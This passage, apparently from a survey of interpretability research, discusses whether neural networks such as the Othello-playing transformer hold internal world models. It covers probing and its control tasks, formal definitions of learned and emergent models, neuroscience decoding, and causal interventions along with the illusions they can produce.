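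Singh and colleagues also tested whether neurons were responsible for particular lines. A move to H3 may be legal because of a diagonal in one game and because of a row in another. For squares outside the middle of the board, switching off the neurons for one line cut a move's probability by more than 90% in 34% of the positions where that line made the move legal. It did so in only 8% of the positions where a different line made the move legal. The effect is selective but far from complete, so other parts of the network must also contribute. They mention other work that found mechanisms for passing changes of ownership from one move to the next, which don't follow rules of this kind.

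The network first works out the board from the moves, then works out the legal moves from the board. A neuron that detects "C3 is yours and D4 is mine" belongs to the second step and needs the board as its input, so such neurons, however many there are, are evidence that the network uses a state model. The rules in the first step, such as the one about A4, are a better reason for doubt, because the network puts its board together from them and they are sometimes wrong.

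Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal predictions may come from positions that its rules handle badly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves combined. This total rises as the game goes on and reaches about 7% by the 58th move. A program that applied the rules of Othello exactly would always give illegal moves zero probability.

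Cao and colleagues also studied how the network responds to games that contain an illegal move. They distinguished moves to an occupied square, moves that capture nothing, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player. Using linear probes on the activations, they could detect whether a move was illegal and which kind it was. They could also detect illegal moves, less reliably, from how much the activations changed between one move and the next. An illegal move scored higher on this measure than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The activations therefore carry information about whether a move is legal, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses it.

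### Evidence for a unified board

Reading the board with linear probes takes 192 separate directions, since each of the 64 squares has three possible states. The probes don't show whether the network has anything in common between "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to describe squares and owners separately. It has one list of numbers **r** for each square and another list **f** for each of the states "mine", "yours" and "empty". It converts the activations into a table of numbers **B** and scores each combination of a square *s* and a state *c* as

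score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀.

D4, with its list **r**, therefore uses the same **f** for "mine" as every other square. This probe classified 99% of squares correctly with 58% as many adjustable values as the linear probes. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to the same size by a standard method that doesn't distinguish squares from owners, accuracy fell to 85%. Edits based on the new probe changed the network's predictions with almost no errors.

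The lists for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never received. About 60% of the squares with the most similar lists are neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares, in rows and columns, accounts for 54% of the variation in how similar their lists are. Some of this comes from the game itself, because neighbouring squares tend to change together. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with a random code for the same boards, distance still accounted for 24% of the variation, so the network adds some geometry of its own. Lee and colleagues claim only that the network's activations can be broken down into squares and owners, not that the network itself stores the two separately.

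A network trained on two games does not seem to develop a separate board for each, which suggests that its board is not tied to one set of rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a player who encloses a row of three or more discs flips only the two at the ends. In another, enclosed discs disappear from the board, and a player can move to any square next to one of their own discs. When probes trained on one game were used to edit the board in the other, the edits worked nearly as well as those made with the second game's own probes.

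A third variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the labels, so that the label for C4 in one version might mean G7 in the other. The directions the network used to encode the two versions looked unrelated until one set was rotated. After a single rotation, the two sets had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. Chawla and colleagues then gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network went on to predict legal moves in the scrambled labels. So the board structure the network learned doesn't depend on which label goes with which square.

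The same list of moves can produce different boards under two sets of rules. When a player encloses three discs in a row, all three flip in ordinary Othello, but the middle one doesn't flip in the first variant. The network seems to handle this with one representation of the board for both games, plus a small mechanism about halfway through its layers that registers which squares differ between them. By adjusting this mechanism, the researchers could steer the network towards either game. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 48% went to ordinary Othello's moves before any change, and the researchers could raise this to 68% or lower it to 1%.

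With the mechanism disabled, the network still gave about 96% of its probability to legal moves, but moves that were legal only in the wrong game became roughly a hundred times more likely. Because the games' rules match for most squares, a test of overall accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

Sharing fails on lists of moves that fit both ordinary Othello and the disappearing-disc game, which almost never occur in random play beyond the first dozen moves. On such lists, probes for ordinary Othello classified 99% of squares correctly, but probes for the other game classified only 67% correctly. The network was in effect no longer tracking both games, only ordinary Othello.

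### Does a model have to be compact?

Whether a bag of heuristics can amount to a model depends partly on what people expect an algorithm to look like inside a network. Any fast parallel calculation tends to look like a mass of local checks. Consider adding two binary numbers. At school, people learn to start on the right and carry ones to the left, one place at a time. A circuit that has to finish in a few steps can't wait for each carry. Instead, it uses the fact that a carry reaches a given place if

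- both digits are 1 in some place further right, and
- at least one digit is 1 in every place in between.

The circuit checks every place where a carry could start, all at the same time. For 0111 + 0001, one small part detects that both numbers end in 1 and that the next two places each contain a 1, which produces a carry into the fourth place. Someone who examined the parts one by one would find only a long list of special cases, but the circuit adds correctly and all the cases follow from one short rule.

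The Othello neurons that detect legal moves could be similar. Every pattern that makes a move legal consists of an empty square, then one or more of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own. A parallel network has to repeat this check for each square and direction, as an ordinary program does when it loops over the board. So finding hundreds of separate detectors doesn't show that the network lacks a general method. This defence works less well for the rule about A4, because that rule only approximates the rule for flipping discs.

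Harding's tests of information, use and misrepresentation also don't assess how a state comes about, so a state can pass all three even if the network produces it through rough guesses and corrections. By these standards, the evidence that the eight-layer network represents the board is strong, whatever Lin and colleagues' rules turn out to be.

Others expect more from a model. Freeborn holds that understanding comes in degrees, and that a system has more of it if its model is compact and supports correct predictions across a wide range of conditions. Freeborn proposes that neural networks typically have a "fractured understanding", made up of locally reliable fragments. The networks' internal variables also often differ from the natural variables of the domain.

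For contrast, Freeborn trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. At first it was right only on the 60% of possible pairs it was trained on, as if it had memorised them. Much later in training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. By then its outputs followed a simple mathematical pattern, as one would expect if they depended on the sum of the two numbers and not on the particular pair.

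Beckmann and Queloz likewise reserve their highest grade of understanding, which they call principled, for networks that replace memorised facts with a compact mechanism connecting those facts. They place the Othello network's ability to track the board one grade lower, as an understanding of the current state of the world. They stress that mechanisms of higher and lower grades can coexist in the same network.

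The two sides can therefore agree that the network has a state model and still disagree about how general its knowledge of the rules is. This disagreement matters in practice because if a network stored the rule for legal moves in one place, a single edit could change it for the whole board. In the Othello network, switching off the neurons for one line mostly affects that line. The mechanism that Chawla and colleagues found does switch the network between games, but the network was trained on both games.

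The existing tests of generalisation don't show whether the network learned one general rule or a separate rule for each line. The games with the missing opening and the boards that no game can reach share many local patterns with the training games, so separate rules would cover them too. A ten-by-ten board would be a harder test, but an unfair one, because the network has no labels for the extra squares. A fairer test would remove from training every game in which a particular line, such as the one from A1 to C3, makes a move legal. A network with one general rule should still recognise that line the first time it matters, while a network with separate rules would have had no examples from which to learn the rule for that line.

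## Reading a model from internal states, and whether it must be interpretable

Most of what researchers know about how the Othello network represents the board began with a probe that could read the board state from the network's activations. Researchers then edited the activations and confirmed that the network uses what the probe found. For many other claims about internal models, a successful probe is nearly the only evidence, and probes can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network.

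A powerful probe may work out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them. The answer may also be easy to read from the input. For example, discs never leave an Othello board, so a probe can tell whether a square is occupied just by checking whether anyone has played there, which it could do equally well from the list of moves without the network.

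### Baselines and control tasks

The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose adjustable values are still random. Such a network scrambles its input but usually preserves the information in it, so the probe's score there shows how much the probe can compute from the input by itself. Probes scored much higher on the trained Othello network than on an untrained one.

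The check doesn't always give such a clear result. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language network, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. A linear probe labelled 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer, and 96.3% from an untrained network that received ELMo's codes for individual words. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word can do well by memorising its label. The small difference between the scores therefore may not mean that the second layer adds almost nothing about grammar.

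Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise:

1. Give every distinct word a random part of speech. "Cat" might become an adverb.
2. Relabel the text to match, so that "cat" is an adverb wherever it occurs.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on the random labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Compare the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

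ELMo can't have encoded labels that the researchers made up afterwards, so the probe must have memorised them.

| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

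The nonlinear probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. It could have memorised the real ones too, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. But in the table, the probe labels words just as accurately from ELMo's second layer as from the untrained network, even though the words are harder to identify from the second layer. It is therefore probably relying on something that ELMo computed about their grammar.

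Hewitt and Liang also found signs that a probe can work out a label itself rather than read it from the model's internal states. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural name, while the linear probe usually labelled it correctly. They suspect that the nonlinear probe separately detected that the word was part of a name and that it looked plural, then combined the two. Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely affected its accuracy on the real labels.

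Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one, but they test only for memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in real text it can be either. A probe therefore does best on random labels by memorising them, and a probe that is bad at memorising might still be good at working out labels from context. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that was least selective on a control task had appeared to be the most selective on other evidence.

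A control should test for the specific shortcut that a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

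An Othello probe might calculate the flips itself rather than reading them from the network. A good control might be to train the same kind of probe to recover the board that the same moves would produce under a made-up rule, such as flipping only the disc next to the new one. Tracking that board wouldn't help the network with its task. If the probe could recover the made-up board about as well as the real one on the squares where they differ, the probe would be doing the calculation.

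### A definition of a world model

The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues builds on this work on probes. It compares two routes from the world to a simplified picture of it. The direct route applies a function φ to the world. For a game of Othello, φ might record who owns each square. The other route goes through the network. Some process of observation α turns the world *w* into an input, such as a list of moves. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into activations, and a function *g* turns the activations into a picture. The network contains a model of the world if the two routes lead to the same picture, at least approximately:

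*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

Li and colleagues also apply this to a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative.

| | Othello network | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| World, *w* | A game in progress | A reviewer with feelings about a product |
| Observation, α | Calling out the moves | Writing the review |
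| Readout, *g* | A linear probe | The value of one neuron |
| Picture, φ(*w*) | Who owns each square | Whether a person would call the review positive |

The definition would be empty if φ and *g* could be any functions. Someone could add up the first ten activations, call the total the game's "mood", and define φ as whatever makes the equation true. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions that researchers choose in advance. For *g*, this might mean linear functions or small networks of a fixed size. Simplicity is harder to define for φ when the thing being modelled, such as a reviewer, has no known mathematical description. In such cases, Li and colleagues suggest using functions that people can understand and describe.

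Two further conditions exclude cases where the model is present but unsurprising. A model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the same picture straight from the input. For the Othello network, a record of which squares are occupied fails this condition because a weighted sum over the list of moves gives the same answer, while a record of who owns each disc passes because ownership depends on flips. If the input and the activations differ greatly in size, comparing them fairly is difficult, so Li and colleagues suggest replacing *f*₁ with a random function, much like the untrained network in the earlier check.

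A model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output. The term does not refer here to abilities that appear suddenly during training. If researchers train a network to print the board, it is unsurprising that its activations contain the board. The Othello network outputs only probabilities for the next move. These show which squares are legal moves, and therefore empty, but boards whose discs have different owners can have the same legal moves.

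These conditions are better at showing whether a discovery tells us something about training than whether a system has a model. A satnav loaded with a street map has a model of the streets, although it didn't work anything out to get one. A learned model also doesn't show that a system could learn others. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both answer every question about the map correctly. Both then receive reports on which of the 15 possible pairs of places are directly connected in a new environment. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using its old one. No number of questions about the first map would have revealed this difference. The Othello network works out a new board for every game, but this doesn't show that it could learn the rules of an unfamiliar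 game.

### Geography in word counts

Li and colleagues give two examples of data that already contain a model of the world. One is a table of how often words occur near each other. Suppose that a researcher takes a thousand mentions of each of three cities and counts how many occur near the words "Lisbon" and "Warsaw" (the numbers are invented):

| City | Near "Lisbon" | Near "Warsaw" | Second minus first |
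|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| Paris | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Berlin | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The last column orders the cities from west to east, and subtraction is one of the simplest functions. Real text has this property because how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports.

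*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much geography such counts contain. Barenholtz trained linear probes on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of 300 numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places, using the data on which Gurnee and Tegmark had tested language models. The score, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on static vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59, and probes on the language model Llama-2 scored about 0.88. The same vectors could also be used to identify which of twelve emotions a character felt in 41% to 51% of stories that never named the emotion, compared with 8% for random guesses.

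Much of the gap on places came from ambiguous names. Barenholtz also tried static vectors based on Wikipedia, with a separate vector for each place instead of each word. These vectors scored 0.79, against about 0.9 for Llama-2 on the same places. Llama-2 was still more precise, with a typical error of 758 km compared with 2,448 km. But a probe can score well just by getting the country right. Always predicting the average location of the correct country would score about 0.96, and Llama-2 was poor at ordering places within a country. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training, the predictions for that continent were worse than guessing its average location. If the activations laid out all places on one consistent map, a probe trained on the other continents should have done better.

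This example doesn't quite fit the definition of "learned". A prompt containing only the word "Madrid" has no counts in it, so a language model has to extract them from its training text. A more useful comparison is with the code that a model looks up for each word fragment before any further processing. Barenholtz found that probes on these codes did about as well as probes on static word vectors. The later layers therefore add a good deal, mostly knowledge of which country a place is in.

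A language model could still build a map from word counts, just as the crow builds its board from calls. Barenholtz accepts this and concludes only that we can't tell from successful decoding whether a model has a map or a set of associations. Researchers can make progress by changing a quantity while keeping the wording almost the same, because associations between words can then explain much less of the result.

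### A whole system in a few readings

Li and colleagues' other example is about systems that change over time. Suppose a network receives the position of a playground swing every tenth of a second and learns to predict the next position. A probe then recovers the swing's speed, which the network was never given. This need not mean the network has discovered any physics, because a linear probe can compute the speed from the raw input by subtracting one position from the next. If the last two positions were 10 cm and 12 cm from the centre, the swing has moved 2 cm in a tenth of a second, so its speed is about 20 cm per second.

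The mathematician Floris Takens proved a far more general result in 1980. Suppose that *n* numbers completely describe a system's state, that the state changes smoothly according to a fixed rule, and that an observer records a single quantity at regular intervals. Under mild conditions, a window of 2*n* + 1 consecutive readings is enough to reconstruct the whole state. Different states give different windows, with similar states giving similar ones. The swing's state consists of its position and speed, so *n* = 2 and five readings are enough, although two will do in this case.

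A researcher who finds the shape of the whole system in a network's activations may therefore have found something that was already in the input. However, Takens's theorem guarantees only a smoothly distorted copy of the state, and for a complicated system, recovering the original quantities from the window may take a very nonlinear calculation. If a linear probe can recover those quantities from the activations but not from the raw readings, the network has undone some of the distortion. So whether the model counts as learned depends on which functions the researcher counts as simple.

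### What a decoder finds and what a brain uses

Neuroscientists similarly train classifiers on brain scans, using patterns of activity in a region to predict, for example, which of two images a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject a common assumption they call the "decoder's dictum", that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false even if representing something mostly means carrying information about it.

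Successful decoding can mislead about what a brain area specialises in, as research on visual motion shows. V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to a particular direction, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet in one study, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from scans of V1 and only 65% from scans of V5/MT+. The classifier may have relied on a slight bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which V5/MT+ doesn't share. Failure to decode can mislead too. Recordings from single neurons show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly encode the identity of faces, but classifiers could not recover it from scans of the same areas.

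Neuroscientists often prefer linear classifiers because a neuron can also add up weighted inputs, so it should be able to read anything a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two patterns, whether or not the brain does. The same is true of neural networks. A linear probe can show that information is available to the next layer of the Othello network, but not that the layer uses it.

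AI researchers can read a network's activations exactly, whereas a brain scanner measures blood flow in cubes of tissue more than two millimetres wide. But a probe can still mislead them. Li and colleagues note that with enough activations to choose from, some linear function will probably pick out some simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

Linking decoded information to behaviour helps show that the brain uses it. In one experiment, people had to tell shapes apart, and researchers could decode the kind of shape from two brain regions. In one region, decoding worked only on trials where the person answered correctly, which suggests that the answers depended on that region. In the other, it worked equally well when the person was wrong. Ritchie and colleagues consider even a link to correct answers too weak by itself, because a region may carry information that only correlates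 with what the brain uses. They want the structure of the activity to predict behaviour in more detail. For instance, people respond faster when the pattern of activity lies further from the classifier's boundary between two categories, as a standard theory of perception predicts.

Decoding can also leave open which code a system uses. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded numbers in binary from features of their decimal digits, because the two codes are systematically related. A successful probe is still evidence, as Wu says, since it shows that the information is there and narrows down what the system might be doing with it.

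### Does a model have to be readable?

The crow's seeds are readable because they lie in a grid on a windowsill. In an essay in The Gradient, Li calls the crow's representation interpretable "compared to in the crow's head", and the original Othello study treated interpretability as part of what makes something a world model. But a crow that used no seeds and kept track of the discs in its brain would model the board just as much, because if someone could alter its memory of D4, its calls would change just as they did after the prank.

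One can still argue that an internal model must be interpretable. Ordinary models, such as maps and architects' models, exist for people to look at, and researchers often search for internal models because they hope to read and steer a system. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pragmatic view in neuroscience, on which a pattern of activity is a representation if researchers can reliably decode its content and if changing it changes behaviour as expected. But on this view, whether a system has a representation depends partly on how good researchers are at decoding. For example, Nanda and colleagues made the Othello board readable to linear probes by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", without changing the network.

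A system can even track a board in a code that hides the discs' colours. Suppose an Othello program tosses a coin before each game. After heads, it stores black discs as 1 and white discs as 0. After tails, it does the opposite. It stores whose turn it is in the same code, so it can play faultlessly without looking at the coin again, finding legal moves and flipping discs just by checking which digits match. Someone who reads the colour of D4 from its digit will be right only half the time. A linear probe can't find "mine" and "yours" either, because these depend on whether two digits match, and no weighted sum can separate matches from mismatches.

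A small nonlinear probe could break this code, but cryptographers have much stronger codes. Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer carry out any calculation on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Anyone with the key can decode each step and see the corresponding step of the ordinary calculation. So a system can use facts without storing them in a format that a simple probe could read. Lampinen and colleagues add that this encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why brains and neural networks tend to use simpler formats.

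A better reason to require interpretability is that it guards against triviality. Without some restriction on the mapping from internal states to the world, Newman's objection applies and every system models everything. But the mapping doesn't have to be interpretable to avoid this, as long as it is short compared with the facts it accounts for and works in new cases. An encrypted board can pass this test, because one key decodes every square in every game. A dictionary that pairs each internal state with a board after the fact fails, because it needs a separate entry for every state and has none for new ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies a similar idea to probes. It scores a probe by the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, and a probe that memorises its answers needs a long message.

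Human understanding can also be a poor guide to which world states to look for in a system. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) discusses Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of falling dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. An observer would naturally track which dominoes are standing, and could explain that nothing knocked this one over. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but no single domino represents that fact. Gupta and Pruthi accept that researchers could add "641 is prime" to the list of states, but warn that the claim that a system has a world model becomes harder to refute if researchers can add any state they like.

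The remaining option, which seems the best, is to treat interpretability as a limit on what observers can find. It explains why the crow with the board in its head is no worse off, and it fits how ordinary networks behave. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned to report both a simple feature of its input and a complicated one, without errors on new examples. The simple feature accounted for more than half of the variation in the activations just before the output, and the complicated one for about 5%. Researchers looking for the strongest patterns would have found the simple feature but could easily have missed the complicated one.

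A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a system has no model, as the first linear probes on the Othello network showed. But a claim that a system has a hidden model still needs evidence, such as behaviour that is hard to explain without one. People can also sometimes control a model without being able to read it. Someone who changed the digit for D4 in the coin-tossing program would change the disc's owner, and therefore the legal moves, even if they didn't know whether a 1 meant black or white.

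## Changing internal states to test whether a model is used

Because a probe can succeed by doing the work itself, or by finding information that the network ignores, researchers increasingly test claims about internal models by editing activations. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a state inside a network represents the Othello board, and the network uses it to choose moves, then changing the state to show another board should change the moves to suit that board.
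2. When researchers change the state in this way, the moves do change to suit the new board.
3. This would be unlikely if the state didn't represent the board or the network didn't use it.
4. So the state probably represents the board, and the network uses it.

The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 3, which is easy to forget. Rain makes the pavement wet, but a wet pavement is poor evidence of rain if street cleaners have just driven past. Most objections to this argument propose a similar alternative explanation for the evidence.

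### How much of the behaviour follows the model

Premise 1 requires a view about which behaviour should change. The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues allows for several answers. In their notation, *z* stands for the network's activations, *g*(*z*) is the picture of the world that a simple function reads from them, and *f*₂ is the rest of the network, which turns *z* into an output. The model is causally complete if the picture alone fixes the output, so that for some function φ₂,

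*f*₂(*z*) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)).

If a network has a complete internal model, anyone who edits that model can predict exactly what the network will do. Li and colleagues think this may be achievable for networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as adding two numbers, dividing the sum and giving the remainder. They don't expect anyone to find a complete model inside ChatGPT.

A model can also be causal but incomplete, which means that it fixes only some aspect of the output. If *h* picks out that aspect, the condition becomes

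*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)).

The aspect has to vary between inputs. Otherwise a model could get credit for "predicting" that a text will contain letters.

For example, Radford and colleagues took the neuron that tracks whether an Amazon review is positive or negative and fixed its value while the network was writing. When the value was zero, the network wrote text that people judged to be negative, and when it was one, the network wrote positive text. Here *g* gives the neuron's value and *h* is a person's judgement of the tone. The model is incomplete because the tone of a review doesn't determine its next character. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that casts doubt on how much the neuron contributes to prediction, but they consider its results unclear.

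The experiment shows that the neuron affects the tone, but it is less clear what the neuron represents. It might represent the reviewer's feelings or the tone of the text so far, or it might work as an instruction about what to write next. In all three cases, a higher value would produce more cheerful text.

Finally, a model is local if these conditions hold only for some states of the world. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues gave a language model English descriptions of a series of actions in a restricted setting, and found that its activations tracked the resulting situation. There was no evidence that this structure explained the language model's behaviour on other kinds of text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

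They also recommend testing the equations on activations that no ordinary input produces. On ordinary inputs, the picture and the output might match only because both depend on the input.

### Swapping states between inputs

Causal abstraction is a more systematic version of the same test. Researchers write a simple algorithm that they think the network follows. They then check whether changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

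*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* works through a small network that receives two pairs of numbers, each number 0 or 1. The network must determine whether the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. In the network, one unit computes how far the first number exceeds the second, and another computes how far the second exceeds the first, with negative results counted as zero. These two units have equal values only when the numbers in the first pair are equal. Two more units do the same for the second pair.

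To test the algorithm with an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input. They then run the base input again, but set the units for the first pair to the values they had on the source input.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Are the pairs alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: 0, 0, 0, 1 | Match | Differ | No |
| Source input: 1, 0, 0, 0 | Differ | Match | No |
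| Base input with the first pair's units from the source | Differ | Differ | Yes |

The network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Neither of the original inputs had the answer "yes", so the swap can't have worked by carrying the answer across. Millière and Buckner describe a simpler swap that leaves this possibility open. A model receives "The capital of Germany is", but part of its activations are taken from a run on "The capital of France is". If it answers "Paris", the swapped part affects the answer, but that part may have contained the idea of France or just the word "Paris".

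*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) scores a proposed algorithm by the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A step in the algorithm rarely corresponds to just a few units in a real network, so researchers train an alignment map, which translates the activations into another list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between runs, translate the list back into activations, and let the network continue. The simplest maps only rotate the activations, so that each new number measures position along some direction. In distributed alignment search, a common method, researchers train the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

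*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a second circuit that shows a problem with this flexibility. One part records whether the first pair matches, but the circuit never uses that record, and another part works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. Yet a one-to-one relabelling turns this circuit into the earlier algorithm. We define "the second pair matches" as true whenever the unused record agrees with the answer. To change "the first pair matches" without changing "the second pair matches", we then have to change both the record and the answer. The output changes as the algorithm predicts, but only because we changed the answer directly.

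### Pathways that normally do nothing

Controlling a system's output by changing an internal state isn't enough to show that the state represents something. Turning a car's steering wheel has a predictable effect on how the car moves, but the wheel doesn't represent the road. Requiring that the state also track what it supposedly represents rules out the steering wheel, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. An edit can combine one state that tracks something with another that steers the output, even if the two are normally unrelated.

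*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number. Of its three internal units, units 1 and 3 hold the input and unit 2 is always zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
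| Input 1, with unit 3 taken from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the sum of units 1 and 2 taken from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the edit raises the sum of units 1 and 2 from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference between them at 1. Unit 1 supplies the information about the input, and unit 2, which is normally dormant, passes it to the output. If we look only at the output, this edit works as well as swapping unit 3.

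Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model can supply "Mary". The researchers looked in two places for a direction in the model's activations that recorded whether the repeated name, John here, was introduced first or second. One was a component in a single layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other was the residual stream, a running total that the layers read from and add to. The scores below show how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

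| Activations swapped | In the minor component | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the minor component, most of the effect depended on activations that can't normally influence the output, and swapping the whole component slightly helped the model. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the minor component after replacing its learned values with random ones, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the component learned.

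They use the same idea to explain why researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing a layer that doesn't appear to store the tower's location. The change may create a new pathway instead of altering a stored fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these directions are illusions. They point out that the swap in the minor component changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They would treat this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that moves the model halfway towards another answer is still important.

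Wu and colleagues also argue that unit 3 in the copying network would fail the check for ignored parts. They calculate that only 20% of the effect of swapping unit 3 survives, but that figure depends on weakening the edit as well as removing the ignored part. At full strength, unit 3 passes the check, but so does the misleading combination of units 1 and 2. Neither method favours unit 3. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the description of this network swaps the two directions. In such a small network, there may be no fact about which one is genuine. They think the distinction is more meaningful in GPT-2, where different components do recognisably different jobs.

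The problem can also arise without dormant pathways. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a competent language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but no other part of the model uses it. A separate direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two. If researchers then copy the combined value from "The woman next to the counter" into the model's processing of "The man next to the counter", the model may continue with "are". They could wrongly conclude that it follows the rule "use plural verbs for women". Using distributed alignment search, Sutter and colleagues found combinations of this kind in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They also found directions that, like the steering wheel, change the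 output but don't distinguish between inputs.

These cases are a serious objection to premise 3 when researchers choose an edit because it produces the right output. The objection is weaker when researchers find a direction by reading the state and then test its effect. A probe trained to read gender in the imaginary model would rely on the extra neuron, and editing that neuron would leave the verbs unchanged. The Othello researchers first trained probes to read the board, then used them to decide how to change the activations. Finding the direction first doesn't rule out a lucky combination, but it removes the training that makes such combinations likely.

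### When the map does the work

Alignment maps don't have to be linear, and some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, causal abstraction can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof's main assumptions are that the network gives the right answers, that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activations at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network has enough units in a suitable order.

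The first assumption means that the activations identify the input completely, so an unlimited map can compute what the algorithm would output after any swap. The second means that the map can always find activations that make the network produce that output. The map can therefore do the algorithm's computation and use the network only to output the result.

In practice, maps can do this even for networks that can't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable values on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm used the order of the names to choose the answer. With flexible maps, its predictions matched the models' outputs after every swap, even for models that had received no training. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

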